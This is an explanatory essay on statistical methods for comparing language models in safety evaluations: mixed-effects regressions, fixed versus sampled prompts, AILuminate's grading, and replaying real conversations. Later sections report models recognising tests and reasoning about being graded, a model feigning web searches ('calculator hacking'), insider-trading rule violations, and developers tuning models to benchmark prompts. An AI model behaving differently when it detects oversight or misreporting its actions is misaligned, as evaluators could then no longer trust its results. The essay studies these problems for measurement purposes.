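Some statisticians think Barr and colleagues' advice to "keep it maximal" goes too far. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items and one condition slows them down by 25 milliseconds. In one scenario, the effect was identical for every person and item, so there was no variation for the slopes to capture. The maximal regression detected the effect in 36% of simulations, compared with 46% for the intercept-only regression. The maximal regression was also stricter than intended, with a false alarm rate of 3% instead of 5%.

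Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the maximal regression and removing random effects that don't noticeably improve its fit. In their simulations, this method detected more real effects when the slopes were small, and kept the false-alarm rate close to the maximal regression's highest rate. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, add that when software can't fit a maximal regression, it is usually because the data contain too little information for so many random effects. Barr and colleagues object to using the data to choose which random effects to keep, mainly because a small experiment may fail to detect a slope that really exists, and the analyst would then remove it and become overconfident.

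Barr and colleagues also corrected the power figures for false alarms by tightening each method's threshold until its false-alarm rate was 5%. With 24 items in both conditions, the maximal regression then found 59% of real effects and the intercept-only one 53%. At least when slopes vary in the population, leaving them out appears to increase power because the regression reports more effects, whether or not they are real.

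The argument for including the slope is stronger for two language models than in psychology. The psychologists' regressions had to estimate slopes for both participants and items, often from a dozen or two of each. A comparison of two models needs only one slope, and the paired test on prompt averages allows for it automatically. If the gap between A and B were exactly the same on all 50 prompts, the slope would be unnecessary, and the paired test would still have a standard error of about 1 point. The only disadvantage would be that a significant result had to exceed 2.01 standard errors instead of 1.96. With five scenarios the threshold would rise to 2.78, which is a real loss of power, but with so few scenarios one unusual case could also easily create a false difference.

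### Yes-or-no answers

The calculations above treat the scores 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers. Baayen counts this among the misconceptions of psycholinguistics and recommends logistic regression, which converts a rate p into the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p), and adds up the parts of a score on that scale. This conversion, called a logit link, keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%, because log odds can take any value. The regression also doesn't estimate repeat noise separately, because the probability p that an answer is unsafe determines the answer's variance, p(1 − p).

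With a logit link, two models differ by the same amount on every prompt if the ratio of their odds is constant. Rates of 12% and 9% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 1.38. If that factor held on every prompt, A would have a rate of 1.4% where B had 1%, and 58% where B had 50%, so the gap would range from less than half a percentage point to 8 points. A model-by-prompt interaction in percentage points can therefore disappear on the logit scale, or appear only there. The analysis still needs a slope, because A can be safer on one prompt and B on another.

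A logistic regression with random effects estimates the unsafe rate for a typical prompt, which can differ a lot from the average rate across prompts. If the prompts' log odds of an unsafe response are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the median prompt has an unsafe rate of 4.7%, but the average rate is about 13%, because a minority of prompts with high rates pulls it up. To get the overall unsafe rate, an evaluator has to convert the predicted log odds into rates across the whole range of prompts and then average those rates.

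If B never gives an unsafe answer, its best-fitting log odds are minus infinity, so an ordinary logistic regression can't produce a usable estimate of the gap. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by combining the data with a prior, a stated assumption about which values are plausible, but the result then depends partly on the prior. When there are dozens of prompts and unsafe answers aren't extremely rare, the paired test on prompt averages is a reasonable alternative that gives the gap directly in percentage points.

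### How AI evaluators adopted the method

Miller (2024) argued for paired analysis using an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, the coding test has only 164, and the multilingual test repeats 250 questions in ten languages. Although Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant once Miller calculates paired standard errors and groups the translations of each question.

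Miller also warns evaluators against removing repeat noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. His example is a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question's score is exactly 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In this example, lowering the temperature replaces noise that repeats could have averaged out with variation that only more questions can reduce.

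Paired tests compare two models at a time, but many evaluations rank several. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method with a regression that has a fixed effect for each model and a random intercept for each question. With two models, it gives the same result as the paired test. With more, the analyst first tests whether the models differ at all, then compares pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. In a simulation of four equally good models, which form six pairs, at least one pair looked significantly different 19% of the time without the correction.

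Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Only two of those three were also significant in the full mixed-effects regression. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033, so whether that pair differed significantly depended on which of two defensible methods the analyst chose.

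His first regression included an intercept for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a gap between models was 1.57 points, and it fell to 1.30 when he added question intercepts. Leaving out a needed slope would have the opposite effect, making the standard error too small. His regression needs no slope for questions because each model answered each question once. If it were applied to repeated answers without averaging them first, the standard error would be too small. It also has no slope for subjects, so it doesn't account for one model being relatively better at law and another at chemistry. Miller's formula for grouped questions does, because it uses the differences between models directly.

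*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version of the mixed-effects analysis with a logit link. The researchers developed it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, for expensive evaluations with little data, where they consider ordinary t-tests unreliable. It uses partial pooling, so the estimated score for a benchmark with few questions also draws on data from related benchmarks and moves toward their scores.

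In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Conventional t-tests and the Bayesian regression find differences on the same two benchmarks, one for coding and one for reasoning. Neither method makes use of the models having answered the same questions. The regression has terms for models, domains and benchmarks but none for individual questions, so the difficulty the models share on each question doesn't cancel out. Because they used only the first answer to each question, omitting question terms doesn't create false certainty, but it probably makes the intervals wider than necessary.

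They also propose concluding that two models perform equally well when the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This is risky if one of the models has few results, because its interval may be so wide that it would contain almost any other model's, whether or not the two perform equally well.

Another example from Luettgau and colleagues is closer to a safety evaluation with repeats. Four models attempted 165 practical tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with ten attempts per task and, for two of the models, several levels of reasoning effort. For most tasks, the models either passed or failed every attempt. A standard logistic regression fits this pattern badly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial distribution, which draws a separate success rate for each combination of model, task and reasoning effort. Like a random slope, this allows one model to do unexpectedly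 well on a particular task. *HiBayES*, a companion web page from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the beta-binomial version fitted the data better than the standard regression.

In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published its own statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks covering science questions, reasoning tasks and multilingual knowledge. They estimated accuracy on the tested questions (benchmark accuracy) separately from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy).

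The usual error bar was too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, although NIST reports that repeated trials made the estimates more precise. Mixed-effects regressions with a logit link gave even narrower intervals. NIST requires the regression to be well specified, and the table above shows why. An interval can be narrow because the analysis is more efficient or because it omits a source of variation, and you can't tell which from the width alone.

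The regressions also estimate how much scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table tasks, models were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their results varied more between questions. Adding repeats would therefore improve precision more for the fallacy score, while adding questions would improve it more for the table score.

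NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as models A and B do in the worked example.

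## The case for limiting claims to the fixed test set

In the worked example, the doubt about which model was safer arose only for untested prompts. The evaluator could limit her claim to the 50 prompts she tested, on which model B gave fewer unsafe answers than model A. That claim needs no assumption about where the prompts came from, and anyone with the prompts and the models can check it. A claim of this kind about a single model's score corresponds to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

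The argument for limiting claims to the tested prompts is that people don't choose them at random. They write safety prompts to cover a policy, to imitate past incidents or to defeat an earlier model. Treating prompts as a random effect, which widens the error bar to account for untested prompts, works only if the tested ones resemble a random draw. Otherwise, the wider error bar describes "prompts like the ones we happened to write," a population that nobody can define more precisely.

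### The replies to Clark in 1976

Clark's rule was to treat stimuli as random whenever they "do not deplete the population from which they were drawn." *Statistical models*, a textbook chapter on analyzing language data, describes the dispute that followed. In 1976 Wike and Church called Clark's definition unorthodox. Under the usual definition, chance selects the levels of a random factor, and the mathematics treats their effects as random variables. Words that a researcher picks by hand don't qualify, even if she could have picked many others.

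Wike and Church's main point was that generality comes from many researchers repeating and varying the work. They wrote that it "is not achieved by using one or another statistical procedure" on a single experiment, and they advised investigators to keep treating their materials as fixed. An evaluator who took this advice would report the result for her 50 prompts, then see whether B also did better on prompts that other teams had written.

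Keith Smith rejected both positions as dogma in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976), an exchange in the same journal. He thought it useful to ask whether an effect would still be convincing if the materials had been a sample. He wrote that authors must defend the generality of their findings "statistically where appropriate, logically always." His question is useful even when the prompts were not chosen at random. The 3-point gap between A and B would not be convincing if the prompts had been a sample, which is a good reason not to generalize from it.

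Clark had already conceded that his method generalizes only to whatever population the non-random selection defines, and that this population can be difficult to identify. In 1979 Coleman proposed that journals require both analyses. He cited the statisticians Cornfield and Tukey, who compared inference to crossing a bridge with two spans. Statistics covers the span from the data to the population sampled, and knowledge of the subject has to cover the span from there to the population of interest.

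### What matching achieves

In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen argued that many experiments never had the problem Clark described. His calculation assumes that the words in each condition are an independent random draw. Experimenters often match the words across conditions, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in every condition. They argued that the ordinary by-subject test, F1, is correct for such designs.

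In the invented experiment with ten nouns and ten verbs, random word selection gave the noun-verb gap a standard deviation of 22 milliseconds. Suppose the experimenter instead pairs each noun with a verb of similar length and frequency, and the true difference within a pair has a standard deviation of only 10 milliseconds. The words then contribute 10/√10, or about 3 milliseconds, to the standard deviation of the gap. If the standard error from participants is still 5 milliseconds, the false alarm rate of F1 falls from about two-thirds to 10%. Perfect matching would reduce it to the intended 5%.

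Min F′ can miss a real effect in the same experiment. If the nouns come out 20 milliseconds faster, F1 is 20²/25 = 16. A by-item test that ignores the pairs still uses the full scatter among words, which gives a squared standard error of 500 and an F2 of 0.8. Min F′ is then 0.76, which is far from significant. The real squared standard error is 25 + 10 = 35, so the correct F is 11.4 and the effect is clear.

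Baguley only partly accepts the argument. A design that restricts which stimuli can appear also restricts the conclusion to the pool they came from, which is acceptable if the researcher claims nothing beyond that pool.

This defense helps less with language models than it did in psychology. Two models that answer the same prompts are already perfectly matched, but the difference between them can still vary from prompt to prompt (the model-by-prompt interaction). Raaijmakers returned to this problem in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), which discusses counterbalanced experiments where only some items show the effect. In one of the paper's constructed data sets, four people respond to eight items in both conditions. The people behave almost identically, so the by-participant statistic, F1, is 1,157. The effect varies so much between items that the by-item statistic,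 F2, is only 5.97 (p = 0.045). The by-item result is the relevant one for comparing two models.

### Testing a general claim by trying to refute it

Yarkoni argued that a general conclusion needs a statistical model that includes the sources of variation it generalizes over. The psychologist Daniël Lakens replied from a falsificationist position, which holds that science advances by trying to refute general claims. On this view, a researcher may propose a general claim without first measuring every way circumstances vary. She derives a prediction for a particular test and drops or narrows the claim if the prediction fails. If the prediction holds, she keeps the claim for now while others look for conditions under which it fails. The single video in the verbal overshadowing project was a fair test on this view, because the general claim implied that the effect would appear with that video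 too.

Limiting claims to the fixed test set suits some safety claims well. A clear rise in unsafe responses in one hazard category refutes the claim "The new version is no worse than the old one in any hazard category." "A is safer than B on average" is harder to refute, because the average depends on the mixture of prompts. If B does better on one test set, a defender of A can always reply that the mixture was wrong. No result can count against the claim until someone specifies the mixture, which means specifying a population of prompts.

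Yarkoni's answer is in the title of his rejoinder, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. A significance test across participants already draws a conclusion about people who were not in the study. A researcher who generalizes to untested people needs a reason not to generalize to untested faces or prompts.

### When the list itself matters

Developers often keep a list of prompts that earlier versions handled badly and rerun it before each release. In this regression test (a software term, unrelated to regression models), each prompt matters in itself, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The developer should also check each prompt separately, because a large change in one may barely move the overall unsafe rate. If one prompt out of 50 goes from never drawing an unsafe answer to drawing one half the time, the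 overall rate rises by 1 percentage point.

Checking every prompt separately requires running each one many times. Suppose the old version answered a prompt safely 20 times out of 20. With a correction for 50 comparisons, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would show a significant change only if the new version gave at least 10 unsafe answers out of 20.

A contract or regulation can also specify a fixed set of prompts and a maximum rate of unsafe responses. Whether a system met that condition depends only on its responses to those prompts. The parties still generalize, but they do so when they choose the prompts.

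Sometimes the population is itself a short list. Suppose a bank's compliance team has written down 60 requests that its assistant must refuse, and the 50 prompts in the worked example are a random draw from them. Statisticians then multiply the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of prompts by the finite-population correction,

√(1 − n/N),

where n is the number of prompts tested and N the number on the list. Here it is √(1 − 50/60), or 0.41. The choice of prompts had contributed 2.34 points to the standard error and the repeats 1.00 point, which combine to 2.55. The correction reduces the first figure to 0.96, so the total falls to √(0.96² + 1.00²), or 1.38 points. The 3-point gap is now about 2.2 standard errors, enough to conclude that B is safer across the whole list.

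If the list had only the 50 tested prompts, the correction would be zero and the standard error would be 1.00, as in the fixed-set analysis. If it had 5,000 prompts, the correction would be 0.995 and the random-sample result would hardly change. The two analyses are therefore the ends of one scale, and an evaluation's place on it depends on how much of the population the evaluator has tested.

Raaijmakers acknowledged that complete lists of items violate the assumptions of a random-effects analysis. But if a valid replication could have used other items, he still thought it was probably best to treat the items as random, because that is the more conservative choice.

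### How AILuminate assigns a grade

AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons, is close to being a standard safety benchmark for chatbots. MLCommons intends it to inform purchasers and support standards bodies and policymakers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three contractors supplied the prompts, some of which imitate naive users who ask directly for something harmful. Others imitate users who know a little about AI safety and might, for example, pretend to be safety researchers. Each test consists of one request and one answer.

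MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard category. Developers can practice on one set, and MLCommons grades their models on the other, which it keeps hidden. A group of judge models labels each answer as a violation or not, and MLCommons also keeps the group's exact makeup secret.

The grade depends on the percentage of violating answers, usually in comparison with a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column assumes a reference score of 4%:

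| Grade | Rule | Violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% violating, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | Between 2% and 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score | 6% to just under 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 12% or more |

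A system with 3% violating answers would be graded Good. If better small open models later lowered the reference rate to 1.5%, the same answers would be graded Fair. The grade therefore depends on the small open models of its time as well as on the test set. Each hazard category also gets its own grade by the same rules.

The 12 hazard categories can count as fixed, since the benchmark tests every category in its standard. Ghosh and colleagues describe the prompts, however, as a sample from an infinite space of language. They list the choice of prompts as a source of uncertainty, although they expect errors by the judge models to matter more.

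With 12,000 prompts, the ordinary standard error of a 3% score is only 0.16 points. A single category has 1,000 prompts, so a category score of 2.5% has a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 3.5%. If the reference score is 4%, that interval includes both the Good and Very Good grades. The uncertainty about new prompts may be larger, because MLCommons let the contractors write some prompts as variants of others.

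### When reports drop the restriction

The obvious objection to limiting a claim is that people soon drop the limit. On its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons says that a good grade indicates low risk only "within the tested scope." Further down, it says without that qualification that higher grades indicate significantly higher levels of safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the grades as evidence that models "perform well on safety tests under normal conditions" and calls them ratings "under standard use." But contractors invented the prompts to imitate malicious or vulnerable users, and none came from recorded conversations.

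Defenders of the fixed-set view can reply that a wider error bar would not have prevented this. Treating AILuminate's prompts as a random sample would support a claim about more prompts from the same three contractors, not about standard use. The remedy is to write the restriction into the claim, as in "fewer violations on AILuminate 1.0." MLCommons similarly requires publishers to name the version, label results from retired versions as obsolete, and present a system as untested if they have changed its system prompt since the test. However, Ghosh and colleagues' own checklist records that MLCommons has not adopted one safeguard, a prominent statement that the benchmark doesn't cover the full range of possible inputs.

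The reply is right about the statistics, but the buyer still has to decide whether to use a system that will receive requests from outside the test. If the evaluator says nothing about those requests, the buyer has to generalize from the results herself, usually knowing less about the prompts than the people who wrote them.

### When developers tune to the test

A developer who knows the test set can also train a model to refuse those particular requests. This is partly the purpose of a private regression list, where each entry is a fault to repair. But it is a serious problem for a public grade, because a model could refuse every prompt in the test set and still comply with a paraphrase.

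MLCommons protects its benchmark mainly by keeping the test prompts secret. It also prohibits developers from analyzing the topics in the hazard categories and tuning a system to refuse them selectively, and it can ban offenders permanently. But MLCommons tests some systems through their developers' own servers, so the companies it is grading receive the hidden prompts.

A system trained on the practice prompts should do better on them than on the hidden ones, so comparing the two scores can reveal some tuning. At a violation rate of about 3%, the difference between two sets of 12,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 0.4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. This check works only because MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, and the fixed-set view was meant to avoid assuming random sampling.

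MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the hidden set, and it watches for signs that systems have overfitted to the old prompts. Rotation makes it harder to tune a system to the test, but the test set is then no longer fixed. Anyone who compares grades from before and after a rotation assumes that the two sets are interchangeable samples from the same population.

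## The case for sampling the situations models meet in use

The random-sample view and the fixed-set view both start from prompts that someone has already chosen. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought the problem began earlier, when researchers choose what to test. He argued that if a conclusion should hold in everyday life, researchers ought to sample everyday situations as carefully as they sample people. He called this representative design.

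### A double standard in sampling

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, complained that psychologists tested many people on very few stimuli. In research on judging others by their appearance, one study had 274 judges and 12 photographs, and another had 323 judges and films of 15 students. In his most extreme case, a newspaper reported that a crowd had failed to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded criminal" seated on the same stage. A psychologist cited this as proof that nobody can judge intelligence from appearance, even though the crowd had judged only two faces.

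Brunswik therefore calculated separate standard errors for people and for situations. In his experiment, 25 people rated photographs of 46 strangers on several traits. The group's average ratings of two traits correlated at 0.62, with a standard error of 0.09 from the choice of photographs. Individual raters' correlations averaged 0.57, with a standard error of 0.04 from the choice of raters. He suspected that situations generally vary more than people do, in which case sampling situations properly may matter more. In a footnote, he passed on a colleague's suggestion to combine the two kinds of error in a single significance test, which is roughly what Clark proposed 17 years later.

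To show that representative design was feasible, Brunswik had an assistant interrupt a student during her daily routine and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In the 93 situations he analyzed, the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the true sizes, so she compensated for distance very well outside the laboratory too. In a passage that Hoffrage and Hertwig quote, Brunswik conceded that his sample might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'," but he thought it far more varied than any laboratory design.

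### Features that occur together

Representative design also preserves how features of a situation occur together. If a laboratory shows every object at the same distance, a larger object always casts a larger image on the eye, and the experimenter can't tell which of the two sizes people are responding to. Brunswik called such features artificially tied. He also warned, in *Representative design and probabilistic theory in a functional psychology* (1955), that an experiment could turn out to be "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality." A factorial design carries this risk because it combines every level of one feature with every level of another equally often, which artificially unties the features and may create cases that hardly ever occur.

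Suppose half the requests a model receives involve violence and half ask for fiction, and the model answers unsafely 40% of the time when a request does both and 5% of the time otherwise. A factorial test with four equal groups gives an unsafe rate of 13.8%. But in use the two features might usually occur together, with 45% of requests having both, 45% having neither, 5% having only violence, and 5% having only fiction. The unsafe rate would then be 20.8%, although each feature is as common as in the test.

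Even Brunswik's followers seldom kept to this part of his program. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 42 of these followers' studies that used made-up cases. The researchers used a factorial design in 33 of them and combined the features representatively in only three. One likely reason is that finding out how features occur together takes a lot of work.

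### How random questions removed an error

Psychologists long believed that people are overconfident about what they know. In a typical experiment, researchers asked people whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and how sure they were of their answer. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time.

In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested that people looked overconfident because of the questions they were asked. Someone asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore is larger might pick Atlanta because it has one of the world's busiest airports. This rule gives the right answer 60% of the time among the 50 largest American cities, but Baltimore is larger. An experimenter who likes surprising answers will choose many pairs like this one, and people who correctly put 60% confidence in the rule will then look overconfident.

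As Dhami and colleagues recount, the 1991 experiment compared hand-picked questions with randomly drawn pairs of German cities:

| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Randomly drawn | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

The random questions were also easier, which might have explained the result. But a later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern after controlling for difficulty.

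Representative sampling doesn't always change a finding. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases, and three of them reported no difference. In a study of car buyers, the two kinds of cases led to different estimates of what the buyers cared about, but both sets predicted further choices equally well.

### Why a random effect cannot repair a biased set

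Treating the hand-picked city questions as a random effect would have widened the error bar around the 13.8 points. It would not have moved the estimate toward zero, because the regression uses the average across the questions in the set to estimate the population average. Bear and Phillips had this problem in mind when they objected to Yarkoni's proposal, arguing that in many studies the variation between stimuli is systematic.

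Strickland and Suben (2012) showed how easily such a bias can enter test materials. They gave student experimenters one of two opposing hypotheses about whether people more readily attribute feelings or intentions to groups such as companies. The students wrote sentences to test their hypothesis, and online participants rated how natural the sentences sounded. The ratings tended to favor whichever hypothesis the writer had received. Since the participants never met the writers, the bias must have come from the sentences.

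More prompts from a biased source make the error harder to notice. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests that people send are direct and 10% are framed as fiction. Model A's unsafe rate is 4 points lower than B's on the direct requests and 16 points higher on the fictional ones. In use, A is therefore safer by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 points. The test writers find fiction more interesting and use it for half their prompts, which makes B look safer by 6 points. Suppose also that, within each kind of request, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 20 points from prompt to prompt. These are typical results when the analysis correctly treats prompts as random:

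| Number of prompts | 95% interval for A minus B | Chance that the interval contains the true −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.2 to 12.2 points | 28% |
| 200 | 2.9 to 9.1 points | 0.1% |
| 800 | 4.5 to 7.5 points | Practically zero |

The interval narrows around 6 points, which is correct for requests that these writers would invent but not for requests that people send.

### What benchmark prompts represent

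Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, made a similar point about tests of language models. An unweighted average score treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from some use of the model, but different applications receive different prompts, and a benchmark seldom matches any of them. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and summarization, none of which was a safety benchmark.

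Researchers grouped prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together, then changed how much each prompt counted within its group. Some models shifted by as many as five places in the ranking. The researchers also weighted the prompts at random 100,000 times. On ANLI, a set of logic questions written to trip up earlier models, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On a set of news articles to summarize, the order of the models almost never changed.

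The swaps on ANLI are weaker evidence than they seem, because giving each prompt its own random weight simulates ordinary sampling error, a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. Two models that swap places half the time are close to a tie. A change in use would shift weight between whole groups of related prompts, for example from fraud to self-harm, and could reverse a lead that looks secure under random weights.

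### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can sample use directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model then labeled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same judge labeled real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

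The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It doesn't represent all use of these models because it leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's sets of hard prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The table shows four cases, with an arrow from the older model's rate to the newer one's:

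| Category and models | In use, per 100,000 replies | Replayed conversations, per 100,000 | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

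On violent wrongdoing, the newer model did worse on the hard prompts but better in use. On harassment, the hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly and the replayed conversations didn't. Both were wrong on sexual content. The rate of disallowed content in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test couldn't show any change.

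The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. They beat the forecasts from hard prompts, at first clearly (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the hard-prompt forecasts look worse than they were, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they don't count the final figure as confirmation.

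The largest prediction error concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even a representative sample of conversations can give inaccurate predictions if the model's tools behave differently in the test.

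Tools are a bigger problem when a model works as an agent, because it may edit files or send messages, which an unreleased model shouldn't do on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model could consult the original session, the code and past tool results, another model could no longer tell simulated work from real work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's system card for that model includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks come from work inside OpenAI, which may differ from what its customers do.

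### Real prompts that are not a representative sample

Researchers outside the companies often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Its prompts are real, but what they represent depends on how researchers select from them.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in casual conversation, uses 322 WildChat messages selected because they triggered violations. These messages are useful for finding faults, but the violation rate on them is a poor guide to how often violations occur. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) uses 14,727 prompts from a pool of 3.2 million conversations, after removing the ones flagged as toxic, which presumably include many of the requests a safety evaluator would want. *TRACE* (2026) combines WildChat with S-Eval, a set of unsafe prompts with added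 attack strategies. It divides the prompts into 20 groups by language and type of risk and draws 1% of each group at random, so every group appears in the test. However, only the harmless prompts come from real conversations, and the balance between harmful and harmless requests reflects the sizes of the two collections rather than what users send.

### Tests that models recognize

Being tested is also a feature that almost all test prompts share and almost no real conversations have. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in use. The variation in results between prompts won't reveal this error, just as it doesn't reveal the effect of a shared writing style.

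Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py." The traditional tests covered coding and mathematics as well as alignment, so the figures don't measure how easily a model would spot a single harmful request.

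A model may also recognize a test when asked without acting on the suspicion, so the researchers checked how often the model considered, in its own reasoning, how someone might be overseeing or grading it. It did so in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. In a September 2026 update to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warned that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside the evidence on models' awareness of tests.

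Publishing a test creates another difference from ordinary use, because later models may learn from the published text. In 2024 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described a scenario that puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information. In 2026 researchers gave the original prompt and 200 rewordings to a range of models, 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3 broke the rule against insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. An evaluator who used only the original prompt would have concluded that Llama 3 usually fails this kind of test.

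The researchers suspected that the models did worse on the published text because it had entered their training data. However, Qwen 3 also did worse on rewordings of about the same length, so length or detail could explain part of the effect. A much shorter version may also put less pressure on the model.

### Changing uses and private conversations

Critics of representative design have objected that researchers can't say exactly which population they are sampling. Brunswik admitted that he had not precisely defined the situations his student represented. For a language model, the population of situations also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week for one model than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations and treating each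 forecast as a statement about the period sampled. Sampling recent conversations won't help much if a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because the old conversations contain no requests for it.

Privacy is a harder obstacle for outsiders, since only the developer has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used instead by replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' models.

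### Rare requests and weights

Ordinary traffic contains few harmful requests. In use, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm 3.7 times per 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 10,000 replies would probably contain no such answers. Even the 700,000 conversations that OpenAI sampled for this model would contain about 26, so the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 20% of its value.

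Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of tests. The evaluator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples the risky ones more heavily, and then weights each result to restore the original proportions. For two strata that make up shares W₁ and W₂ of the traffic and have unsafe rates p₁ and p₂,

overall unsafe rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂.

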